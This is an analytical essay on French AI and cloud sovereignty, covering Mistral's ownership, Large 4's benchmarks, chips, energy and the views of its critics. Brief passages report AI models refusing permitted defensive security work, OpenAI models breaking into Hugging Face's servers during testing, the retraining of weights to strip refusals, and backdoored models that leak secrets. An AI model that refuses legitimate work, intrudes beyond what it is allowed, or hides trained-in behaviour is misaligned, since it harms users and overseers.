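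France also defended Mistral's interests in Brussels. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper against binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The three governments feared that such rules would burden Europe's few model developers more than their American rivals, and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, argued publicly for the same outcome.

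They got only part of what they wanted. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, with lighter duties for open-source models. Providers must also assess risks and report incidents for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Macron complained in December 2023 that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

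On 26 February 2024, before the EU AI Act's final adoption, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft invested €15 million and offered Mistral Large, a new closed-weight model, on its Azure cloud. Several members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had understood the argument for lighter rules to be about European independence. The investment was too small to give Microsoft control, but Mistral needed Azure to reach customers, the same dependence on American distribution that French cloud companies complain of.

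### Who owns the company

In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its main shareholder with a stake of about 11 per cent, according to Reuters' *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion.

A year later Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round that a European technology company has completed. Samsung led the round, with two co-leaders, the investment firm PSG Equity and the €5 billion or so Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (TNW, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, 2026). ASML invested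 another €400 million and kept its 11 per cent stake (Techzine, *ASML maintains stake in Mistral with 400 million*). The other investors include Nvidia, BlackRock, Andreessen Horowitz, BNP Paribas and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

Mensch told the National Assembly's inquiry in May 2026 that less than 30 per cent of Mistral was held by American investors, according to The Decoder, or by foreign investors, according to French Tech Journal. The Decoder's account is easier to reconcile with the stake held by ASML, a Dutch company. Mensch said he would have preferred European capital but could not find enough.

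By a rough calculation, the €3 billion of new shares from the September round make up about 14 per cent of Mistral at its €21 billion valuation, so the round cannot have given Samsung control. American holdings of just under 30 per cent would have shrunk to about 26 per cent before any new purchases. If non-European investors bought everything except ASML's part, the non-European share would come close to SecNumCloud's limit of 39 per cent. The true share is probably lower, given the Scaleup Europe Fund's role. A few more such rounds could still disqualify Mistral from hosting sensitive state data itself, though a French host could run its models.

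### Mistral Large 4

Mistral previewed its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. It has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at any moment. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

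*Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that Mistral's Large 4 puts France third in the world, behind the United States and China. Large 4 trails the best models of both countries by a wide margin. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the preview scored 38 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind open models from four Chinese companies.

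Three weeks later the firm replaced the index with a version in which 60 per cent of the tests are private or have secret answers. The preview fell to 25, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Eleven other models with published or promised weights lost similar amounts, so the public tests had probably overstated the ability of open models in general. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about 12 points behind the best closed model, and so some 20 ahead of Large 4. The finished version of Large 4 scores 26, the tenth highest of the 23 models compared in Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026).

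Large 4 does better at programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, it scored 41 per cent, against 40 per cent for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (for the Mythos score, see Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral published blind comparisons of code in which graders preferred Large 4 to three Chinese models but chose it over Opus 5.5 only 22 per cent of the time.

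Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was also the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. On the company's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, however, it scores 51 per cent, behind Xiaomi's MiMo at 56 and a DeepSeek model at 57. It leads on one test of reproducing and patching real software flaws, but Maier notes that several American models score near zero there because they refuse the task. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) names the cost of running the model as its main weakness. The preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability.

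Stock says that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access", which is true of a copy the user has already downloaded. A ministry with Large 4 on its own machines could have ignored an order like the one of June 2026, and it could inspect, adapt and keep using the model even if Mistral failed or changed owners.

Although Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it can keep its next model closed, as it did with a model in 2024. Large 4's licence requires a company that sells the model as a service to buy a separate commercial licence, so a French cloud provider would need one to offer it to hospitals. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill about a terabyte of memory, so running the model requires a rack of expensive chips that only foreign companies make.

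### Chips and data centres

Nvidia supplies the chips on which Mistral trains and also owns shares in the company. The US government could slow Mistral down by restricting exports of the next generation of chips, without touching the model itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries. It would have divided Europe by exempting France but not Poland, but the Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. If the US restricted exports to France, chips already there would keep working, so the damage would build up over years as they aged.

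The Cour des comptes asked the government for a "realistic ambition" on components, and no French plan includes creating a rival to Nvidia. France has concentrated on data centres and their power supply.

At the February 2025 summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the coming years. Nearly all of it was private or foreign money, mostly for data centres. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30 billion to €50 billion, the Canadian investor Brookfield €20 billion and the British cloud company Fluidstack €10 billion, together more than half the total. The French group Iliad promised €3 billion.

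Little of this could have been built by now. By the government's investment conference in May 2025, companies had specified projects worth less than a fifth of the total. One of the largest is a campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, which the Emirati fund MGX is developing with Bpifrance, Nvidia and Mistral. Its first part is due to open in 2028. Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, which Stock calls "a fraction of what all the competitors use". It has borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a data centre outside Paris.

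Electricity is the one layer where France is strong. Its nuclear plants, dams, wind farms and solar farms together produce more low-carbon electricity than the country uses, and Macron advertised this at the summit with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Developers responded by reserving electrical capacity for data centres. The National Assembly's inquiry found that these reservations equalled 24 per cent of the installed capacity of the French nuclear fleet and could still rise. The fleet has about 63 gigawatts installed, so the reservations come to about 15 gigawatts, or 1,500 times the power of the cluster that trained Large 4. Developers may never use all the power they have reserved.

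Chatelain concludes that the great majority of the projects will benefit the hyperscalers. She accepts that France has enough electricity overall, but finds that congestion on local networks makes data centres compete with other users who want to replace fossil fuels. Her conclusion about the hyperscalers is awkward for the government, because a data centre in Fouju or Marseille adds to French autonomy only if a European company controls what runs in it. The investment still brings construction work and tax revenue, and landlords such as Brookfield can rent to European tenants. But to fill 15 gigawatts, Mistral and its European peers would need far more money than they have, and the pledges included no reserved space for them.

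### The Paris summit and the dangers of AI

The summit also marked a change in how governments discussed AI. The British government had held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps make weapons or escapes human control. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs, public-interest uses and energy. Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, said beforehand that the organisers did not want to talk only about risks.

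About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American objection was broader. Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned Europe against tight regulation of American companies.

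Safety researchers criticised the French hosts for nearly the opposite reason. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, had just led an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley to inform summits like this one. The declaration hardly used it. Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

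France answered that AI already does harm through job losses, disinformation, energy use and the concentration of power in a few companies, and that a country without its own AI will have no say in how others make it safe. Mensch has gone further, dismissing talk of artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most tasks, as close to religion. The argument about influence is partly right, since a government with no laboratories has little to bargain with. But it doesn't justify leaving the gravest risks off the agenda, and the United Kingdom had influence in 2023 without a leading model developer of its own.

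France created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025 to do the technical work. INESIA is part of the international network of AI safety institutes. It has no separate legal existence and coordinates ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a state office that analyses digital platforms. It therefore has access to capable engineers without the cost of a new agency, but it has no staff or powers of its own to hold back a dangerous model.

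Large 4 shows where the doctrine conflicts with safety concerns. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. But Maier notes that anyone who has the weights can retrain them to remove the refusals. Copies of the weights cannot be recalled, which prevents Washington from taking the model away from a French ministry but also prevents Mistral from withdrawing it from a criminal.

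The model has probably also crossed the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. About 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, working for two months at a third of their rated 16-bit speed, perform roughly 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. If so, Mistral is now subject to the stricter rules that the French government tried to keep out of the law in 2023.

### Match the frontier or control what is good enough

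The case for a French frontier model, one of the most capable in the world, is strongest in cybersecurity. Mythos can find flaws in software and suggest how to exploit them. If only American companies have such a tool, the French army must either let it read military code or leave flaws for an enemy to find. Mensch told the inquiry that the army should refuse to share its code, because the dependence would be almost impossible to reverse. According to French Tech Journal, he also argued that Europe cannot rebuild its cloud industry by starting with cheap storage and servers, where it has neither volume nor margins. He thinks it must start with profitable AI services and expand into infrastructure from there. A company whose models are far behind its competitors' cannot earn those margins. Midy's comparison with the atomic bomb in June 2026 rests on the same premise, that coming second is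 worth little.

Mistral stated the other view best when it announced its funding in September. The company wrote that people in the first wave of generative AI asked who could build the most powerful model, and that they now ask how to use AI without surrendering control. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters, or a tax office that uses it to sort mail, would suffer far more from losing the service than from using a model that scores slightly lower on benchmarks. Chatelain also prefers this course, though for different reasons. She wants frugal, open-source AI that uses less energy and that the public can examine.

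An incident in July 2026 supports the second view even in cybersecurity. According to Nolan, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Hugging Face's defenders turned to Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work on safety grounds, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They found a weaker model under their own control more useful than a stronger one run by another company. Mensch similarly undercut his own case when he told the inquiry that Mistral's or Chinese models could find the same flaws as Mythos.

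But if France doesn't need the most capable models, it could use Chinese ones, which anyone can download. Stock objects that China may restrict exports and that a supplier could train a model to leak secrets. The first objection applies only to later versions, since by his own argument nobody can withdraw weights that are already public. The second is more serious, because no one can yet inspect a trillion parameters and rule out hidden behaviour. That risk may be reason enough for an army or a ministry to pay for a less capable European model.

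The standard for a "good enough" model also rises over time, because attackers will use the best models available and office workers will expect what their counterparts abroad have. A French model can therefore trail the frontier by some distance, but it must keep improving, and each improvement costs more than the last. Mistral planned to spend about €1 billion on research and development in 2026, roughly its target for annual revenue by the end of the year. That is enough to pay for a model like Large 4 but not for the computing power behind Mythos. Macron's attempt in June to negotiate access for "trusted partners" suggests that he recognises this limit.

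## Three groups of critics, and the points that divide them from the doctrine

Atlanticists believe Europe is safest as a close ally of the United States and should secure American technology by agreement instead of replacing it. They think France should have been negotiating for access all along, as Macron did in June. Free-market critics care more about prices and quality, and civil-liberties groups doubt that a French supplier protects anyone from the French state.

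### The Atlanticist case

NATO's European members rely on the United States for nuclear protection and much of their intelligence. Atlanticists argue that a government that trusts Washington with its defence gains little safety by refusing American cloud services, and may become less safe. In *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence institute, expects critics to argue that sovereignty rules would keep European armed forces from using the most advanced tools. France has sometimes acted on similar reasoning. Its domestic intelligence service extended its partnership with Palantir in December 2025, six months before the government told parliament about a French replacement.

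According to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), US Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable on 18 February 2026 telling diplomats to oppose laws that restrict how American companies handle foreigners' data. Rubio wrote that such laws raise costs and security risks, hold back AI and can enable censorship. He accused China of combining attractive infrastructure projects with data policies that serve surveillance. Atlanticists conclude that quarrels between allies over hosting help Chinese suppliers.

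Washington has also threatened retaliation. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions if the EU kept applying its digital rules to American companies. They included Mistral and Capgemini, which co-owns Bleu. The European Commission has tried to ease the conflict. RUSI notes that in the week the Commission proposed CADA, it also committed to joining Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI, chips, minerals and export controls.

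Some EU governments share these reservations. *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American free-market think tank, says that the Nordic and Baltic states and the Netherlands reportedly preferred reducing particular risks to adopting a strict European-only rule. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who represents EuroStack, a group of European technology companies, gave the National Assembly's inquiry a different account. She said that the Dutch and Danish positions were close to France's, and that Germany largely agreed but its industry could not admit it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2026).

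Both accounts may be right, because a government can choose to buy fewer American products and still resist a European law that obliges it to. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) lists eight motions that the Dutch parliament passed in 2025 in favour of replacing dominant software. Copenhagen and Aarhus decided to replace such software the same year, partly because of uncertainty about the American administration.

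Atlanticists rely on contracts and trusted partnerships to address the remaining risks. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. CADA's level 3 exception for approved countries allows some partnership. Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU’s tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, expects the United States to be among the trusted countries. But the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, said that the CLOUD Act makes level 3 very difficult for American companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

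Caffarra replies that nobody proposes breaking with the United States, that Europe could not do so anyway, and that lobbyists spread the fear of "decoupling". The model withdrawal of June 2026 supports a stronger reply, since "trusted partner" had no legal meaning that day. The threat against Mistral and Capgemini is the kind of pressure the doctrine's supporters warn about, although a government may still have good reason to give way. The China argument is weaker, because the French ownership rules exclude Chinese suppliers too. The doctrine addresses the armed forces' dependence less fully, and the Franco-German definition omits it.

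### The free-market case

Free-market critics focus on what European users would lose if foreign providers were excluded. ICLE found that only one of the four winners of the Commission's tender for sovereign cloud services appeared in the top three tiers of ClusterMAX, a ranking of rented AI computing clusters by the consultancy SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis estimates that training a language model costs about 15 per cent more on a third-tier cluster than on a second-tier one at the same hourly price, because more computing time is wasted. Europe cannot quickly build better clusters, because chips, memory and packaging will remain scarce until at least 2027 and the largest buyers have already reserved much of the capacity. Excluding foreign providers would therefore limit Europeans' access to computing power without creating a European alternative.

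ICLE limits this argument to the most advanced AI and accepts that the cost may be modest for smaller open-weight models. It published the brief in May 2026, when it feared that European businesses would lose access to Claude, GPT and Gemini because of European rules. A few weeks later, the US government cut off their access to two Claude models.

A preference for European suppliers may also fail to help them. Meyers points out that the top level of CADA requires providers to show that no foreign company controls the development of any software component, which few European firms could do without significant work. American companies have more staff and experience to meet the lower levels. *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech* (Lauwereys, 2026) reports that the European providers' own association, CISPE, made a similar complaint in July, warning that most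 independent providers could not meet the conditions.

French critics add that the state has weakened French companies. In *Politique numérique d'Emmanuel Macron*, a report for the liberal-conservative Institut Thomas More, Dalmont (2025) argues that European rules put the same duties on start-ups as on the American giants, while French money goes to scattered projects. Yet he regrets that European law forbids a national preference in public purchasing.

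Other critics want to make it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. *Breaking Barriers to Cloud Customer Choice* (Bauer, Dugo and Pandya, 2025) claims that interoperable cloud services and related reforms could add more than €1.2 trillion to the EU economy. The Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group that includes Google, commissioned the study. France and Germany also consider easy switching part of sovereignty, so the two sides could agree on this point.

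### One estimate of the cost

The best-known estimate comes from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade. *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements* (Bauer and Lamprecht, 2023) calculates what the EU would lose if EUCS adopted the French immunity rules. It uses a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how a change in one market affects prices and output in others.

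The model treated the rules as a trade barrier high enough to stop cross-border trade in the affected cloud services. European providers, with about 13 per cent of their home market, could replace only part of the lost supply. The model also included the productivity gains that Europe would miss as foreign services improved. The results depend heavily on who must obey the rules.

| Scenario | Main users covered | Annual loss after about two years |
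|---|---|---|
| Broad | All government services and much of industry, finance and retail | 3.9% of EU GDP (€610 billion) |
| Medium | Public services, education, health, and much of finance and transport | 2.0% (€317 billion) |
| Narrow | The most sensitive uses, mainly in public services, education and health | 0.2% (€29 billion) |

Bauer and Lamprecht attribute the broad scenario to the French government because ministers had spoken of extending the rules to private companies, but French law has never gone that far. The Commission expects CADA to close 1 to 10 per cent of government cloud contracts to non-EU providers, according to Meyers. Even the narrow scenario assumes a larger share. The model also treats foreign technology as lost, which ignores the trusted cloud, and it leaves out the benefit of avoiding a cut-off. CCIA Europe, a trade association that represents large American technology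 companies, funded the study. The study's figures are a reasonable warning against imposing SecNumCloud on the whole economy, but they are little help in estimating the cost of France's current rules.

### Cloudwatt and Numergy

Critics of state investment can also cite a French precedent. In 2011 the government planned a national cloud company, Andromède, with Orange, Thales and Dassault Systèmes. In *Question écrite n° 119124*, the deputy Lagarde put the state's share at €135 million and described the aim as a "French giant" beyond the reach of the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001. The partners fell out, and in 2012 the state backed two competing companies. According to *Orange confirms Cloudwatt acquisition*, it put €75 million into Cloudwatt, alongside Orange and Thales, and €75 million into Numergy, founded by the telecoms company SFR and the computer maker Bull.

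Cloudwatt and Numergy had promised combined sales of nearly €1 billion in 2017. For 2014, Cloudwatt announced sales of €2 million and Numergy €6 million, mostly from SFR, according to Cloud Temple, a French competitor. Orange bought the state's third of Cloudwatt in March 2015 (Direction générale des entreprises, *L'Etat annonce l'acquisition par Orange de sa participation dans Cloudwatt*, 2015), and SFR later took over Numergy. Cloudwatt was due to close in February 2020, and its customers could move to an Orange service that ran on software and servers from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Maleval's *Cloudwatt to Close Service in February 2020* (2019).

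The state invested €150 million, and its final loss was that amount less whatever it recovered from selling its shares. A case study from Université Laval lists a poor understanding of the technology among the causes of the failure. The state had also divided its money between two newcomers without requiring any administration to buy from them. OVH, which received none of this money, now has sales of about €1 billion a year. State-run clouds can work when they have users from the start. The state's own clouds, Nubo and Pi, first served the ministries that built them and cost about €55 million, according to testimony to the Assemblée nationale.

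### The case for public purchasing

Yann Lechelle, a former head of Scaleway who also spoke for EuroStack, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that Europe had naively thought financing supply was enough. He believes private money will follow once companies have orders. By his figures, Europe pays foreign digital suppliers €260 billion to €300 billion a year, and redirecting 1 to 3 per cent of that would double or triple local companies' sales. The redirected amount would be €2.6 billion to €9 billion, several times OVHcloud's revenue, so the claim is plausible if the money goes to a few companies.

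Maya Noël, who heads France Digitale, an association of more than 2,000 start-ups and investors, argues that only Europe has obeyed the rules of free trade. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2026), she said that the United States opens about 30 per cent of its public procurement to foreign suppliers, while Europe opens about 80 per cent. By her argument, a European preference would correct an existing imbalance.

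Noël's testimony also shows the limits of the argument. She admitted that her members often choose American clouds because French ones do not fully meet their needs and because American suppliers offer free credits. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, said he had checked the medical start-ups that attacked SecNumCloud during the debate on the SREN law and found that all of them had received credits from Amazon. Caffarra puts private demand, which public purchasing can influence only indirectly, at 80 per cent of the total. The Commission wants European providers to hold 30 per cent of the European market by 2035, up from about 15 per cent now, but its most optimistic scenario reaches only 17 per cent, according to Agence Europe.

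### The civil-liberties case

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association founded in 2008, opposes mass surveillance by any state or company. It objects that a French or European owner protects people from the US government but not from the French government, and that the French police can do far more to a French resident than the FBI can.

La Quadrature's main example is algorithmic video surveillance, software that analyses camera images to detect events automatically. The law on the 2024 Paris Olympics allowed a trial for eight kinds of event, including crowd surges and abandoned bags, but not facial recognition. A French company, Wintics, supplied the software in Paris. An official evaluation found uneven results, but Parliament voted to extend the trial from March 2025 to March 2027. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it did not belong in a law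 on transport security. The government then put a longer extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. La Quadrature had warned that the Games would be used to make an exceptional measure permanent. Running the software on a sovereign cloud would not have prevented the trial or the attempts to extend it.

During the negotiations on the AI Act, France also pressed for a full exemption for national security. The final text exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, even when a private company operates them. France also resisted a complete ban on police use of live facial recognition, which the Act permits in listed cases such as an imminent terrorist threat.

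French surveillance law has some of the features that French politicians criticise in American law. Since 2015, intelligence services have been able to require telecoms operators to run algorithms on connection data to look for signs of terrorism. La Quadrature helped bring a case in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in October 2020, that a state may not require operators to keep everyone's traffic and location data unless the state faces a serious threat to national security. The French government asked the Conseil d'État to set the ruling aside. The Conseil declined in April 2021, but found that such a threat existed and left most of the system in place.

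Free-software advocates made a related argument to the 2026 inquiry, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 38* (2026). Étienne Gonnu of April, an association that promotes free software, asked the deputies to stop looking for a "champion" and to look beyond nationality. Pierre-Yves Gosset spoke for Framasoft, a non-profit whose online tools serve more than two million people a month. He wants an internet independent of both giant companies and governments that might put citizens under surveillance. Renaud Chaput described Mastodon, a social network of more than 7,000 independent servers, on which no company can impose its views. Gonnu acknowledged that free software is only a minimum condition for autonomy, because the police can use it too and publishing a surveillance system's code does not stop anyone from running it.

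Defenders of the doctrine can answer that French residents have remedies against their own state. They can vote and sue. La Quadrature won part of its case in Luxembourg, and the Constitutional Council stopped the first extension. Guillou, the French judge under American sanctions, has no comparable remedy. This difference is a good reason to keep data under European jurisdiction. But the courts provide the protection, and the supplier's nationality helps only by keeping foreign authorities out.

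### How likely is a cut-off?

The known cases are mostly narrow. Meyers recalls that in 2010 American payment companies, under pressure from Washington, stopped Europeans from donating to WikiLeaks. Later cases include the sanctions on Guillou and the model withdrawal of June 2026. The clearest case of coercion against a government is Ukraine, a partner of the United States but not a treaty ally. In March 2025 Washington suspended intelligence sharing and access to some satellite images for about a week, until Kyiv accepted an American ceasefire proposal. No American government has cut an ally off from ordinary cloud services.

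Even a small risk can justify precautions if the loss would be large. In ECIPE's broad scenario, losing American cloud services across much of the economy would cost roughly €610 billion a year. At a probability of 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is about €6 billion. The Commission estimates that moving public systems under CADA would cost between €820 million and €4.4 billion in total, according to Agence Europe. This comparison overstates the case for CADA, because the move would protect only a small part of the economy and so prevent only a small part of the loss. The argument therefore supports protecting the services whose failure would do the most damage and leaving most others as they are.

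The doctrine would be much less convincing if the US government gave its allies a written guarantee of access and kept it through a serious dispute. It would be more convincing if an American order stopped a European service and came with a demand to a European government.

### What replacement costs in money and quality

The cost of replacing foreign software varies by product. The education ministry offers free-software tools to all its 1.2 million staff, and its file-sharing service has 300,000 active users, according to testimony to the Assemblée nationale. The tax administration does not use Microsoft Office, but it pays Oracle €8.5 million a year for databases that support online tax returns, among other things. Its officials told the Assemblée nationale that replacing the databases would be slow and expensive. The most capable AI models have no European substitute.

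The Commission estimates that a medium-sized town would spend around €1 million a year for five years to move about 30 per cent of its systems. It also predicts that public authorities would save €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years, but a large part of the savings would come from buying jointly, which they could also do with American suppliers.

Sarkar examined 22 decisions by European public bodies to replace dominant software and found that most cited cost or lock-in before 2020 and sovereignty afterwards. In more than 700 comments on an online forum, he found some people willing to accept weaker features. But people who discuss leaving American software are probably keener to switch than the employees who would have to use the replacement. Operators of vital infrastructure still depend heavily on American clouds, perhaps because they put cybersecurity before sovereignty, as ministers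 heard at the Assemblée nationale.

The health data platform could supply better evidence during its move from Azure to Scaleway. If it published costs, outages and researchers' waiting times for both services, buyers could compare them on the same work.

### Control when the chips and capital are foreign

Lechelle argues that foreign chips are less dangerous than foreign services because a buyer owns a chip but only rents a service. He is right about existing machines, but not about future growth. The Commission found in its tender that no European company could avoid foreign-controlled hardware, and according to Meyers it relaxed the requirement to do so in CADA. The Commission judged that three of the tender's four winners offered services that no party outside the EU could block. It gave S3NS, which uses Google's technology, a lower rating.

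European ownership also gives incomplete legal protection. ICLE cites *King v. OVH*, which concerned a Canadian production order for data that OVHcloud held in Europe. OVHcloud does business in Canada, so it is subject to Canadian courts. An American subsidiary could similarly expose a French group, though less than an American parent would. Foreign capital within SecNumCloud's limits matters less.

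Every country depends on others for some technology, so Meyers wants Europe to seek control instead by developing products that the United States cannot do without. ASML's chip-making machines are the obvious example, but they have not made Europe immune to pressure, since the Dutch government restricted their export to China after American lobbying.

ANSSI could test the technical side by asking S3NS, Bleu and Scaleway to run copies of their systems, containing no real data, for six months without updates or help from foreign suppliers. It would then see what failed and how soon. The legal side needs a court ruling on whether American authorities can obtain a French group's European data through its American subsidiary.

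### The state's sovereignty or the citizens'

Official definitions leave this open. CADA uses "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 72 times in 129 pages without defining either, according to *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* (Szczepanski, 2026). The European Parliament briefing notes that the Commission's research centre has proposed a definition that includes empowering people through rights and skills. SecNumCloud, the most developed French instrument, protects organisations from foreign authorities but does not limit what French authorities may demand.

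The government's policy on encryption can show whom it means sovereignty to serve, though no evidence can settle whom sovereignty ought to serve. If only the users hold the keys, neither the American nor the French government can read their messages. In March 2025 the interior minister, Bruno Retailleau, supported a clause in a drug trafficking bill that would have required messaging services to give investigators access to encrypted conversations. Opponents warned that criminals and foreign spies could exploit the same access, and the National Assembly rejected the clause. A law that protected such encryption from French authorities as well as foreign ones would give citizens a form of sovereignty they could use against their own state.
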